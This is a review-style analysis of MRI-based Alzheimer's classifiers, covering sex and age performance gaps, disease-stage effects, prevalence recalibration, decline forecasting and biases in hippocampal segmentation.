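The logistic regression, which outperformed the network overall, did slightly but significantly better in women than in men. The share of women in its training data had no significant effect on its performance, and a version trained only on men worked as well for women as one trained only on women.

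As women replaced men in the training set, the network's performance tended to improve in both sexes, which the X-ray studies would not predict. The trend was significant only among people with MCI, for AUC in men and for accuracy in both sexes. No trend was significant in the task the network was trained on, separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people.

Among people in the sample with Alzheimer's disease or progressive MCI, women were also younger than men, averaging 72.0 years compared with 75.7. Adding women to the training set therefore lowered the average age of its patients, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of sex from that of age.

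Petersen and colleagues repeated the experiment with age, dividing people at the median of 73. This time, younger people did benefit from making up more of the training data. When their share rose from none to all, the logistic regression's accuracy for them on the Alzheimer's task rose by about 7 points, and the network's accuracy in younger people with MCI rose by about 8 points. Performance in older people tended to fall, though not significantly.

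Age had two significant effects, both on accuracy, which depends on the decision threshold, and none on AUC. This fits the way age shifts scores, because a threshold tuned on older people is too high for younger ones. Sex showed no comparable pattern, which suggests that men's and women's scores do not differ by a simple shift.

### Too few women, or a link between sex and diagnosis

Networks trained on equal numbers of women and men performed better on women, and a regression trained on no women still performed well on them. These results don't fit the most familiar explanation for sex gaps in medicine, a shortage of women in the data.

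Training data can also cause a sex gap by linking sex to diagnosis. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) showed that networks can identify a person's sex from a brain scan. On ADNI scans, two types of network identified men and women with F1 scores from 0.87 to 0.93. The F1 score combines missed cases and false identifications, and its maximum is 1.

Then they built training sets in which most patients were of one sex and most healthy people of the other, and reversed the pairing in the test set. A network that used sex to predict diagnosis would be wrong about most of the test set. These networks performed significantly worse than networks whose training and test sets had the same mix. Accuracy generally rose for combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for rare ones.

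Achara and colleagues also checked whether the networks trained on skewed data had begun to use sex-related anatomy. They measured how much the importance of each brain region changed when the training data became skewed, and compared the changes with the regions that a sex classifier relied on. The rank correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across two skewed datasets and two types of network. Part of that agreement is automatic, because both measurements subtract the same baseline network. When they allowed for this with a permutation test, the correlation remained significant for only one of the two datasets.

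The experiment shows that networks can use sex as a shortcut when it correlates with diagnosis in the training data. The two are slightly correlated in ordinary ADNI samples, because a larger share of the men have the disease. But Klingenberg and colleagues removed this correlation by balancing the sexes within each diagnosis, so something else must explain the gap they found between the sexes.

### Head size

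Men's heads are larger on average, so a network that relies on absolute tissue volume might misclassify their scans. *Precise diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease based on sex-specific gray matter characteristics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that intracranial volume in its ADNI sample averaged about 1,380 cm³ in healthy women and 1,540 cm³ in healthy men. The averages for patients were almost the same.

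The available evidence suggests that head size does not explain why classifiers do better in women. The non-linear alignment that Klingenberg and colleagues used removes most of the difference in size before the scan reaches the network. Petersen and colleagues' logistic regression included intracranial volume as one of its four inputs, so it could account for head size when using the size of the hippocampus, and it still did better in women.

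Aligned scans still contain information about sex, however. Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, aligned their scans to a template and removed the skulls. Their best network still identified sex almost perfectly in UK Biobank (AUC 1.00) and fairly well in three other cohorts (AUC 0.85 to 0.91). Head size may play no direct part after alignment, but other anatomical differences between the sexes remain and could affect a classifier.

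### Diagnosis at a different point in the disease

Patients with the same symptoms can have different amounts of atrophy. If women's brains have shrunk more than men's by the time they are diagnosed, their scans will be easier to classify, even when both sexes score the same on cognitive tests. The 432-person study does not rule out this explanation, because its male and female patients had matched symptom scores but may have lost different amounts of tissue.

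*Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease* (Massoumzadeh, Powles and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 brain-imaging studies, describes an early advantage for women in verbal memory. Cognitively normal women with amyloid in the brain keep their scores on word-learning tests, while men with amyloid do worse. By the MCI stage the advantage has gone, and women with amyloid score below men. Because memory tests help to decide who counts as impaired, the early advantage could delay a woman's diagnosis until the disease has done more damage. Several studies in the review also found more tau, the protein that forms tangles in Alzheimer's disease, in women with amyloid than in men with amyloid. In one early-onset cohort, women and men had similar MMSE scores, but women had more amyloid and tau.

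Petersen and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that women may decline more than men with the same amount of brain pathology and so be diagnosed earlier in the disease. They argue that this might make women more useful as training examples and would also explain the better results in women. The benefit for training is plausible, since milder patients could help a network detect subtler atrophy, and the gains from adding women did appear in people with MCI. The explanation for the better results in women is harder to accept, because patients at an earlier stage should have less atrophy and so be harder to detect.

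The same dispute applies to healthy people. Klingenberg and colleagues cite evidence that men tolerate Alzheimer's pathology better than women do. If so, more healthy men would have hidden atrophy, which fits the lower specificity in men. The verbal-memory findings imply that more healthy women would have hidden disease, so the network should have raised more false alarms among women.

Klingenberg and colleagues recommend looking at amyloid and tau levels, which would test whether the timing of diagnosis explains the sex difference better than symptom scores would. If a network still detected Alzheimer's more easily in one sex when men and women had the same tau levels and symptoms, the timing of diagnosis could not be the reason.

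### More varied atrophy in men

Men's brains vary more in size than women's, and Alzheimer's disease may also take more varied forms in men. Klingenberg and colleagues cite an analysis of ADNI in which female patients formed one group by their clinical and biological features, while male patients formed two. They also cite work showing that a form of the disease that spares the hippocampus is more common in men. A network that relies on hippocampal shrinkage would miss these patients. This would also explain why the logistic regression, which depends on the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, did better in women.

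The relevance maps look like direct support, since relevance varied more among male patients. But the greater variation could be a result of the poorer performance rather than a cause of it. The relevance in a map adds up to the network's score, so a patient whom the network misses has little relevance anywhere. In a crude case where every detected patient has the same relevance and every missed patient has none, the coefficient of variation depends only on sensitivity:

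CV = √((1 − sensitivity) / sensitivity)

With the measured sensitivities, it would be 0.44 in women and 0.64 in men, a difference of about 45%. The observed difference of 10–30% is smaller, so the maps would look this way even if atrophy were equally varied in both sexes.

Chen and colleagues selected brain regions that differ between healthy men and women and also shrink in Alzheimer's disease, then measured how the volumes of these regions correlate with one another across people. The disease significantly changed the connections of two regions in women and seven in men. This suggests more widespread damage in men, but wider damage should make male patients easier to detect. The sample also contained 473 men and only 299 women, so the same amount of change was more likely to reach significance in men.

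### Chance

The p-values in the 432-person study are very small, about two in a million for balanced accuracy, but the tests treat the 50 networks as independent even though they shared test patients. Each test set contained nine women and nine men with Alzheimer's disease, so the sensitivity gap means the networks missed about one more man than woman per test set. Ten random draws of this size would include only about 50 different patients of each sex. With so few patients, the AUC gap of 0.088 is roughly twice its standard error. The gap is probably not due to chance alone, but its true size could be much smaller.

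A similar problem affects the regression's better results in women. For MCI, the p-value was about 6 × 10⁻²², but all 125 versions of the regression scored the same 514 people. The p-value therefore shows that retraining the model would give the same result, but it is much weaker evidence that testing a new group of people would.

Other studies sometimes find the gap reversed, as expected if chance or the choice of model contributes much to it. Sarica, Pelagi and colleagues (2024), in *Sex Differences in Conversion Risk from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Disease*, built separate models for men and women to predict who would progress from MCI to Alzheimer's disease. The men's model scored 0.87 on its test data and the women's 0.79. These models performed a different task, however, using a set of dementia biomarkers instead of whole scans. *A confounder controlled machine learning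 approach* used functional MRI, which records brain activity instead of anatomy. Its classifier identified Alzheimer's disease slightly more accurately in men, but the difference was not significant.

### Newer models on the same cohort

The A4-MR test includes four times as many ADNI participants as the 2023 study. As in their analysis of age, D'souza and colleagues trained only a probe, a small classifier on top of the frozen foundation model. With a probe trained on everyone, the AUC for Alzheimer's disease was 0.870 in women and 0.892 in men. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the gap in the 2023 study.

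Based on a rough calculation from this result, the true gap probably lies between 3 points in women's favour and 7 points in men's, on a 100-point AUC scale. This assumes that men and women make up about the same proportions of patients and healthy people as in other ADNI samples. The 8.8-point advantage for women in the 2023 study falls outside that range.

Both studies used ADNI, though not exactly the same people. The most accurate version of A4-MR used only the hippocampus, the amygdala and the neighbouring part of the ventricle. If many men had a form of the disease that spares the hippocampus, or if male patients had less atrophy when diagnosed, this version should have done clearly worse in men. A large part of the 2023 gap therefore probably comes from the network and its small training set rather than from biological differences in men's brains.

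D'souza and colleagues also trained probes on women only and on men only. The table gives the AUC for Alzheimer's disease.

| Probe trained on | Tested on women | Tested on men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Men only | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Everyone | 0.870 | 0.892 |

The sex of the training group made no significant difference, although results from the earlier convolutional network had suggested that women might be better training examples. A probe trained only on one sex did not perform better for that sex. The probe trained on everyone, which had about twice as much data, performed best for both.

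Chen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about separate models. Theirs had an AUC of 0.951 for women and 0.916 for men, compared with 0.901 for a model trained on both. But they appear to have chosen the brain regions for each model using all participants, including the test set, and they also calculated these AUCs on all participants. Both choices inflate measured performance. They didn't report the mixed model's results separately for men and women, so it is unclear which sex, if either, benefited from a separate model. Klingenberg and colleagues could not test separate models because halving their training data caused a large drop in accuracy.

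Some foundation models performed differently for men and women. BrainIAC, which other researchers built specifically for brain MRI, had an AUC 8.3 points higher in men than in women for distinguishing MCI from normal cognition. With one threshold for both sexes, its sensitivity was 29.5 points higher in men. With MedImageInsight, a general model for medical images, the gap depended on the training data in an unexpected way. When tested on women, a probe trained only on women did 9.2 points worse than one trained only on men.

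Separating MCI from normal cognition is hard, and even A4-MR's best AUC was only 0.636. D'souza and colleagues also compared several models on three tasks and three patient or scanner characteristics, so a few significant gaps would turn up by chance. But BrainIAC's gap in sensitivity is too large to dismiss, and a hospital using the model with a single threshold would miss far more cases in women than in men.

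Results from two other 2026 models support the view that sex gaps are often small. *Parcel2Progression* (2026) reports two sets of results for the final diagnosis. The equalized-odds gap, which measures how far sensitivity and false-positive rates differ between groups, was 0.03 and 0.11 by sex, against 0.16 and 0.19 by age. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a test outside the research cohorts, on patients from the New York hospital system NYU Langone. AUCs for four conditions, including dementia, were broadly similar across subgroups, and the main exceptions involved scanner makes rather than patient groups.

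### Brain-age prediction

Researchers can use brain-age models to look for sex differences in accuracy without the uncertainties of diagnosis, because everyone's true age is on record. The usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are too high or too low.

Piçarra and Glocker (2023), in *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction*, trained a convolutional network to predict brain age on 1,215 scans from two British collections and tested it on 42,786 people in UK Biobank. Almost any difference is statistically significant in a sample that large, so they drew 126 people at random from each of six groups, formed by sex and by White, Asian or Black ethnicity, and repeated the draw ten times. Errors were significantly larger in men than in women (p = 0.008) and were largest in Black men.

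Piçarra and Glocker suggest that performance was worse for men because the training data contained fewer of them. This is a poor explanation for the sex gap, since the numbers were close to equal, at 582 men and 643 women. It may explain the results for Black participants, because the training data included only 14 people recorded as Black.

Juglan and colleagues had far more training data, from 34,918 people aged 40 to 71 in UK Biobank, 52% of them women. They tested their best network on data from a UK Biobank centre left out of training, and then on healthy people of similar ages from three other datasets.

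| Test cohort | Women / men | Error in women (years) | Error in men (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, held-out centre | 6,784 / 5,688 | 2.56 | 2.77 |
| Dallas Lifespan Brain Study | 83 / 49 | 4.85 | 4.62 |
| Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative | 43 / 65 | 4.98 | 5.32 |
| IXI | 189 / 130 | 5.54 | 6.23 |

The network was more accurate for women in three cohorts and for men in the Dallas study. In the UK Biobank test, the gap between the sexes is about six times its likely standard error, so it is almost certainly real, but it is only two and a half months. The gaps in the other cohorts are up to three times as large, but all could be due to chance in samples of this size. Juglan and colleagues conclude that the network has no substantial sex bias. Changing the cohort had a much larger effect than sex did, with errors roughly doubling outside UK Biobank for both men and women.

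A gap of a few months would matter little in most uses of brain age, but larger errors could mislead. Piçarra and Glocker cite an earlier study in which each extra year of predicted brain age was associated with a 6.1% higher risk of death between the ages of 72 and 80. Their own network's errors differed by one to two years between ethnic groups, enough to change how a doctor would read one person's result.

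Training on one sex does more harm in brain-age prediction than in Alzheimer's detection. A4-MR showed no significant sex gap in brain age when its probe was trained on both sexes, but when D'souza and colleagues trained brain-age probes on only one sex, every model did worse on the other. Differences in ventricle size can cause this. In the German population sample that Cantré and colleagues measured, men in their sixties had larger lateral ventricles on average than women in their seventies. Unless preprocessing removes the difference in head size, a model trained only on women will tend to overestimate a healthy 65-year-old man's age by about ten years.

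## Disease stage and classifiers trained on clear cases

Disease stage affects a classifier's accuracy far more than the patient's age or sex. D'souza and colleagues got a best AUC of 0.881 for separating Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, but only 0.636 for separating mild cognitive impairment (MCI) from normal cognition. If scores follow bell curves, the average person with Alzheimer's scores 1.7 standard deviations above the average healthy person, and the average person with MCI scores only 0.5 above, so the MCI and healthy curves share about 80% of their area.

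This drop occurs because the scans contain less information about MCI. The researchers trained a separate probe for MCI, so the drop doesn't reflect a failure to transfer from one task to another. The probe also had enough examples, since the sample held more than twice as many people with MCI as with dementia. As a check, D'souza and colleagues took image features from randomly placed boxes instead of boxes around the hippocampus and its neighbours. The random boxes gave an AUC of 0.649 for dementia and 0.569 for MCI, so using the anatomical boxes raised the AUC by 23 points for dementia and 7 for MCI.

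Other models show a similar drop. In *AdaptAD*, Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify people as cognitively normal, having MCI or having Alzheimer's disease. The model reads one T1-weighted scan as 16 thin slabs, cut at the same template positions through the medial temporal lobe in every person. Its core is a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers kept that network's weights fixed and trained only 3.5 million of the model's 89 million parameters, using 597 ADNI participants.

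| Study | Comparison group | AUC, Alzheimer's disease | AUC, MCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Everyone else | 0.892 | 0.626 |
| D'souza and colleagues | Cognitively normal | 0.881 | 0.636 |
| Lepcha and colleagues | Cognitively normal | 0.916 | 0.685 |

Liu and colleagues' comparison is harder for MCI because "everyone else" includes people with more atrophy as well as people with less. Their network scored almost the same (0.892 and 0.625) on the outside NACC collection, so its weakness on MCI is not specific to ADNI.

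AdaptAD's higher figure for MCI could be partly due to sex. In its sample, 59% of the people with MCI were men, compared with 41% of the healthy people, so a program that classified every man as impaired and every woman as healthy would have an AUC of 0.59. The effect is probably small, because a model that relied on sex would have a clearly lower AUC within each sex than overall. Averaged over the three diagnostic groups, AdaptAD's AUC was 0.770 in women, 0.720 in men and 0.751 overall.

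### Early atrophy and the decision threshold

A model trained only on established dementia and healthy controls, like the ones Petersen and colleagues tested on MCI, can also miss many people at earlier stages of disease. Suppose healthy people's scores average 0 and dementia patients' scores average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Training places the threshold near the midpoint, at 1, where the model catches 84% of patients and wrongly flags 16% of healthy people. People halfway between health and dementia have an expected score of 1, so the model catches half of them. It catches 31% of those a quarter of the way along. Lowering the threshold to 0 would catch 84% of the halfway group but also flag half of all healthy people.

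In ADNI, the average hippocampal volume for people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) lies about midway between the averages for healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, which are 0.6 ml apart. The UK Biobank charts imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 ml among healthy women of 65. With that spread, about one healthy person in five has a smaller hippocampus than the average person with MCI, but only about one in fifteen has a smaller one than the average person with Alzheimer's disease.

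Training on clear cases may also lead a model to rely on late signs of disease. Lepcha and colleagues mapped which parts of the scan most influenced AdaptAD's output for Alzheimer's disease. The lateral ventricles had 2.8 times the influence that their size would predict, and the hippocampus 1.7 times. The ventricles also had more than twice their expected influence in six other image-based models. Because ventricle size varies so much among healthy older people, it is probably a poorer guide in the first years of the disease. But a stronger focus on the hippocampal region did not guarantee better results, since MedicalNet, the model most focused on that region, scored lower than AdaptAD on ADNI.

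### What the MCI label groups together

An AUC of 0.636 fits two very different pictures of MCI. In one, everybody with MCI has slight atrophy, half a standard deviation on the model's scale. In the other, 36% of the group look exactly like dementia patients and 64% look exactly like healthy people. The AUC of a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUCs of its parts, so the second picture gives

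0.36 × 0.881 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.64

In the first explanation, the model is weak on early disease, while in the second it still detects Alzheimer's atrophy as well as ever, and the AUC is low because the group includes people whose impairment has some other cause or will never progress.

Follow-up data suggest that the second picture is at least partly right. From AdaptAD's three probabilities, Lepcha and colleagues calculated a disease score:

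s = P(MCI) + 2 × P(AD)

The score runs from 0 for a confident "normal" to 2 for a confident "Alzheimer's disease". Of 143 people with MCI, split into thirds by this score, 21 had a dementia diagnosis recorded in ADNI after the scan, of whom 17 were in the top third, 3 in the middle and 1 in the bottom. After three years, an estimated 65% of the top third were still free of dementia, against 96% of the bottom third, though only 15 people in the top third were followed for that long without a dementia diagnosis.

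Liu and colleagues had found the same tendency in a much smaller group of people with MCI. Of the 18 whose first scan their network classed as Alzheimer's disease, 23% (about four people) progressed, compared with 9% (about two people) of the other 26. This is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the newer result. Some of the scans counted as errors because the person's label was MCI are early detections.

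Genetic data also show how mixed the MCI group is. The ε4 variant of the APOE gene is the strongest common genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. In AdaptAD's ADNI sample, 64% of people with Alzheimer's disease carried it, compared with 34% of people with MCI and 34% of healthy people, so Alzheimer's disease was probably not the cause of many of the MCI cases. In the ADNI scans that Liu and colleagues used, however, carriers accounted for 52% of the MCI scans and 29% of the healthy ones.

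The timing of the scans may explain the difference. Most of AdaptAD's scans come from follow-up visits, typically two years after a person joined ADNI, and the label is the diagnosis at that visit. Anyone whose MCI had progressed to Alzheimer's by then was labeled an Alzheimer's patient, so the remaining MCI group would more often have had stable impairment. If so, the MCI label covers different populations within the same cohort depending on when people are scanned, and one study's AUC for MCI poorly predicts another's.

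### Milder patients in a second cohort

Alzheimer's disease is also a broad label. Lepcha and colleagues tested AdaptAD on OASIS-3, a collection of scans and clinical data from Washington University in St. Louis. Before the test, they recorded cryptographic fingerprints of every file the model used, and they ran the test only once, so they could not have adjusted the model to suit the new data.

| | ADNI | OASIS-3 |
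|---|---|---|
| Normal / MCI / Alzheimer's disease | 311 / 165 / 121 | 738 / 66 / 189 |
| Share impaired (MCI or Alzheimer's disease) | 48% | 26% |
| Average CDR sum of boxes, Alzheimer's patients | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Average MMSE, Alzheimer's patients | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| Average age, healthy people | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Average age, Alzheimer's patients | 75.1 | 75.0 |

The model recognised 80% of the healthy people but only 42% of the Alzheimer's patients. It classified 38% of the patients as MCI and the remaining 20% as normal. Lepcha and colleagues attribute this to the milder disease in OASIS-3, where 126 of the 189 Alzheimer's patients had an overall Clinical Dementia Rating of only 0.5. That rating is typical of MCI in ADNI, the dataset on which the model learned to distinguish MCI from Alzheimer's. The explanation is convincing for the patients classified as MCI, but less so for those classified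 as normal.

The problem doesn't show in the headline measure, the AUC averaged over the three groups, which was higher on OASIS-3 than on ADNI for all ten models compared. AdaptAD's was 0.745 on the 421 ADNI participants whom every model could score and 0.780 on OASIS-3. Lepcha and colleagues conclude that the OASIS-3 cohort is easier, not that the models improved, and the way the measure is calculated supports them. Each of the three AUCs compares one group with everybody else. For healthy people, everybody else is mostly people with MCI in ADNI, who are hard to tell from normal, and mostly people with Alzheimer's disease in OASIS-3. Reweighting AdaptAD's ADNI results to the OASIS-3 mix raises the AUC for healthy people against the rest from about 0.78 to about 0.86, with no change in the model or in how ill anybody is. The younger healthy group in OASIS-3 probably raised the AUC as well.

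Calibration got much worse in OASIS-3, where every model over-predicted impairment. For AdaptAD and three others, the predicted probability of impairment was too high across the whole range, by 24 to 27 percentage points on average. Since 26% of the people were impaired, these four models' average predicted probability must have been about 50%.

### The standard correction for prevalence

Lepcha and colleagues blame the over-prediction on the change in prevalence, and a standard correction exists for that. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person is ill are the odds before the scan multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the scan. If only the prevalence has changed, the evidence still has the same strength, and it is enough to swap one set of starting odds for the other:

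new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Here π₁ is the prevalence on which the model's scores are based, and π₂ is the prevalence where the model is now used. Impairment falls from 48% in ADNI to 26% in OASIS-3, so the starting odds fall from 0.92 to 0.35, a ratio of 0.38. A score of 0.60 means odds of 1.5. Multiplying by 0.38 gives 0.57, which is a probability of 0.36, so a scan scored as probably impaired in ADNI would be scored as probably healthy in OASIS-3.

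The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking. Lepcha and colleagues therefore advise new sites to use the ranking as it is, but to recalibrate before relying on the probabilities.

Prevalence cannot be the whole explanation, though. A model calibrated to ADNI would give an average probability of 48% there. Moving it to a cohort with fewer and milder patients should lower that average, but in OASIS-3 it was about 50%. The most likely cause is that Lepcha and colleagues gave the three groups equal total weight in training and again in calibration, a common way to stop the largest group from dominating. The resulting scores suit a population in which each group makes up a third and two-thirds of people are impaired. The starting odds of impairment are then 2, not 0.92, and a score of 0.60 should become 0.21. A hospital that took the 48% from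 a table of the training data would therefore have corrected the scores by too little.

The label "impaired" can also mislead because it combines MCI and Alzheimer's disease, and the mix differs between datasets. MCI accounted for 58% of impaired people in ADNI but 26% in OASIS-3. Overall, MCI was about four times rarer in OASIS-3 than in ADNI, while Alzheimer's disease was almost as common. Applying the correction to each condition separately, again starting from ADNI's actual proportions, gives different results for the same 60% total probability of impairment. A person with a 50% probability of MCI and 10% of Alzheimer's disease ends up with a 27% chance of impairment, while a person with 10% for MCI and 50% for Alzheimer's disease ends up with 46%.

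### Why it fails when severity changes too

Adjusting the starting odds for a new place assumes that its patients resemble those in the training data. If their disease is milder, the strength of the evidence from a scan changes as well as the starting odds, and the adjustment cannot correct for that.

Suppose again that healthy people's scans average 0 and training patients average 2, and that the model learned from a cohort in which 48% were ill. In the new clinic 26% are ill, and its patients average only 1. The corrected model calculates

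log-odds = 2 × score − 2 − 1.05

but the right formula for these patients is

log-odds = score − 0.5 − 1.05

| Scan score | Original model | After the correction | True chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% | 18% |
| 1.24 | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 88% | 72% |

The corrected model predicts almost no risk of disease in people whose scans look normal, although nearly one in five of them is ill, because mild disease often leaves a normal-looking scan. It also still overstates the risk for people with the highest predictions.

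The correction also causes the model to miss more of these milder patients. With a cutoff of 50% probability, the model finds 48% of them before the correction and 30% after it, because the correction makes it less likely to flag any given person.

A clinic that does not know its own prevalence might estimate it from its unlabelled scans, by working out what mix of healthy people and patients would produce them. Here the average score across the clinic is 0.26. If the clinic assumed that patients average 2, it would estimate that 13% of people are ill, half the true figure, and would then correct the scores much too far.

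Lepcha and colleagues suggest re-estimating the prevalence or refitting the model's constant terms on a small local sample. Both remedies shift the log-odds by a fixed amount. In the example, the multiplier on the score also has to change from 2 to 1, and estimating that takes local patients with reliable diagnoses. Even perfect recalibration would not restore the AUC, which falls from 0.92 to 0.76 because the patients are harder to tell from healthy people.

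### Predicting decline

Severity shifts also hurt models that forecast the course of the disease. In *Quantifying generalization error in machine learning prediction of cognitive decline*, Hüppi, Langer and Vieira (2026) predicted the yearly change in each person's CDR sum of boxes and MMSE scores. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and gave it brain volumes, cortical thickness, cognitive tests, demographics, genes and health records. The data came from 1,237 people in ADNI and 662 in OASIS-3. They trained the model on one cohort and tested it on the other, in both directions.

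Errors grew with the severity of impairment, age and the number of ε4 copies, and were larger in men. For the model trained on OASIS-3 and tested on ADNI, the average error in yearly MMSE change was 0.79 points overall, but 1.07 among people with MCI or dementia.

Part of the severity gap arises because a patient's score can change by several points a year, which allows much larger forecasting errors. Healthy people barely change, so a forecast of no change is nearly always right for them. In OASIS-3, 55% of participants started with a CDR sum of boxes of 0 and stayed there, and nearly all of them were healthy controls. Hüppi and colleagues acknowledge this effect, which makes absolute errors overstate how much worse the model is at forecasting for sicker people.

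Floor effects do not explain the direction of the errors in MCI. The model trained on OASIS-3 and tested on ADNI wrongly predicted worsening for 30% of the people with MCI whose CDR scores improved. The OASIS-3 sample contained 509 healthy controls, 111 people with dementia and only 12 with MCI, so the model was trained almost entirely on clear cases.

Forecasts based on brain scans transferred worst to a new dataset. Hüppi and colleagues scored forecasts by R², the share of the variation between people that a model explains, where 0 is no better than forecasting the average for everyone. Using brain measurements alone, a model trained and tested within OASIS-3 had an R² of 0.23 for the CDR sum of boxes. A model trained on ADNI and tested on OASIS-3 had an R² of −0.02 for the same measure and −0.15 for the MMSE.

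On average, ADNI participants declined almost twice as fast as OASIS-3 participants. A model that applied ADNI's average rate of decline to OASIS-3 would lose about 0.12 of R² on the CDR measure, roughly half of the observed loss. A fixed correction, like the one for prevalence, could recover that half. Hüppi and colleagues went further and reselected the test participants so that their rates of decline matched the training cohort's. This improved some measures and worsened others, and the gap between cohorts remained.

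The effect of age is harder to interpret because impairment becomes more common with age, so the two effects overlap. AdaptAD's average AUC in ADNI followed a similar pattern, falling from 0.794 in people under 70 to 0.751 in those aged 70 to 80 and 0.709 in those 80 and over. Lepcha and colleagues warn that the mix of disease stages differs between such subgroups, so the lower AUC does not necessarily mean that older brains are harder to classify.

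### Symptoms as a target for an anatomical model

Every label in these studies comes from symptoms, but the models' only input is anatomy. Symptoms and anatomy are loosely related, and the relation is weaker early in the disease. The rank correlation between AdaptAD's disease score and the CDR sum of boxes was 0.59 among people with Alzheimer's disease, 0.21 among those with MCI and 0.10 among healthy people. The narrow range of symptoms in the milder groups lowers the last two figures somewhat, but even a model that measured atrophy perfectly would often disagree with the clinician about who has MCI.

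Some of that disagreement comes from the labels. In OASIS-3, a person with a CDR of 0.5 counts as an Alzheimer's patient if the clinician named Alzheimer's dementia as the main diagnosis, and as MCI if the clinician recorded impairment without dementia. The most common wording behind the MCI label is "uncertain dementia", recorded at 471 of 599 visits in the full collection. Two people with the same CDR and the same atrophy can therefore be put in different classes because one doctor was more certain than the other.

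Lepcha and colleagues had planned for this and scored AdaptAD a second time with labels based on the CDR alone, which reclassified those 126 mild Alzheimer's patients as MCI. The average share of each group that the model classified correctly rose from 54.5% to 61.3%. The model and almost all the scans were the same, so the change of definition raised the average by nearly seven points, more than most of the differences between competing models on either set of labels.

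Keeping symptoms as the target is defensible because they are why patients seek help. A model that detected atrophy in people who function well could alarm many who will never develop dementia. Clinical labels also exist for thousands of scans, far more than have amyloid and tau measurements. Biological labels would not be easy to predict from MRI, because amyloid builds up years before the brain visibly shrinks.

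However, the symptom label is an unfair test of whether a model reads anatomy correctly, especially for MCI. Hüppi and colleagues call the diagnostic threshold "somewhat artificial" and prefer to predict a rate of change. Models can also be judged against patients' later diagnoses, and AdaptAD looks considerably better by that standard than by its AUC for MCI.

Such targets also have a practical advantage. A doctor who orders a scan has already examined the patient and knows the symptoms, so a model that only reconstructs the clinical stage adds little. A forecast could add something, though perhaps not much. When Hüppi and colleagues added brain measurements to the clinical data, the R² for yearly change in the CDR sum of boxes rose from 0.35 to 0.42 within OASIS-3, but only from 0.39 to 0.41 within ADNI.

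## Segmentation of shrunken and lesioned brains

Some classifiers and forecasting models use measured brain volumes, so an error in outlining a structure causes an error in the patient's score. The outline depends on both the scan and the example brains that developers used to build the segmentation program, and the examples matter most where the scan is hard to read.

### Built-in assumptions about shape

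Atlas-based programs start from brains that experts have labelled by hand. The program warps these brains onto the new scan, counts how often each position belonged to the hippocampus, and combines that frequency with the brightness of the voxel:

P(hippocampus | brightness, position) ∝ P(brightness | hippocampus) × P(hippocampus | position)

The assumption of normal anatomy enters through the position term. If that term gives a voxel a 70% chance of being hippocampus, but the voxel is dark and that darkness is 50 times more likely in fluid than in brain tissue, the chance falls to about 4%. But at the front end, where the hippocampus touches the amygdala, the two look almost the same on a scan. Brightness doesn't help tell them apart there, so the chance stays at about 70% and the program labels the voxel as hippocampus even if the patient's hippocampus no longer reaches that far.

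Neural networks have no explicit map of positions, but training adjusts their weights until the output matches the labels. Where the border is invisible, the best guess is therefore wherever it usually lay in the training brains. *Evaluating Traditional, Deep Learning and Subfield Methods for Automatically Segmenting the Hippocampus* (Sghirripa, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data of ten programs. HippUnfold's developers trained it on young adults. FastSurfer learned from labels produced by FreeSurfer, an older atlas-based program, so it can copy FreeSurfer's mistakes. SynthSeg learned from synthetic images with random contrast, but their anatomy came from real segmentations.

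If these assumptions pull unusual structures towards the average, measured volumes should vary less between people than true volumes do. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues, 2025) compares volumes of the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain, in 78 young adults. On the right side, the standard deviation was 126 mm³ when an anatomist traced the structure by hand. It was 62 to 79 mm³ with an atlas-based method, depending on whose brains served as atlases, and 91 to 115 mm³ with nnU-Net, a widely used network. Some of the extra variation in the manual volumes may come from the anatomist's inconsistency.

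### Hippocampal volumes in Alzheimer's disease

Sghirripa and colleagues ran eight of their ten programs on ADNI scans with manual outlines, leaving out two whose developers had trained them on the same scans. The healthy, MCI and Alzheimer's disease groups each had about 45 people. The table gives the average volume of one hippocampus for seven of the programs. The last column gives the AUC that each program's volumes would have for separating patients from controls, calculated from the group averages and spreads assuming normally distributed volumes.

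| Method | Alzheimer's disease (ml) | Healthy (ml) | Error in patients | Error in healthy people | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tracing | 2.42 | 3.17 | – | – | 0.84 |
| FreeSurfer | 3.05 | 3.76 | +26% | +19% | 0.80 |
| SynthSeg | 3.13 | 3.92 | +29% | +24% | 0.84 |
| FastSurfer | 3.03 | 3.86 | +25% | +22% | 0.84 |
| FIRST | 2.96 | 3.71 | +22% | +17% | 0.83 |
| Hippodeep | 2.17 | 2.98 | −10% | −6% | 0.85 |
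| HippUnfold | 2.04 | 2.59 | −16% | −18% | 0.82 |
| HSF | 4.13 | 4.44 | +71% | +40% | 0.63 |

Five of the seven segmentation methods overestimate the volume of the hippocampus, all by a larger percentage in patients. Most of the excess lies along the border with the amygdala, where the position term or its learned equivalent has the most influence.

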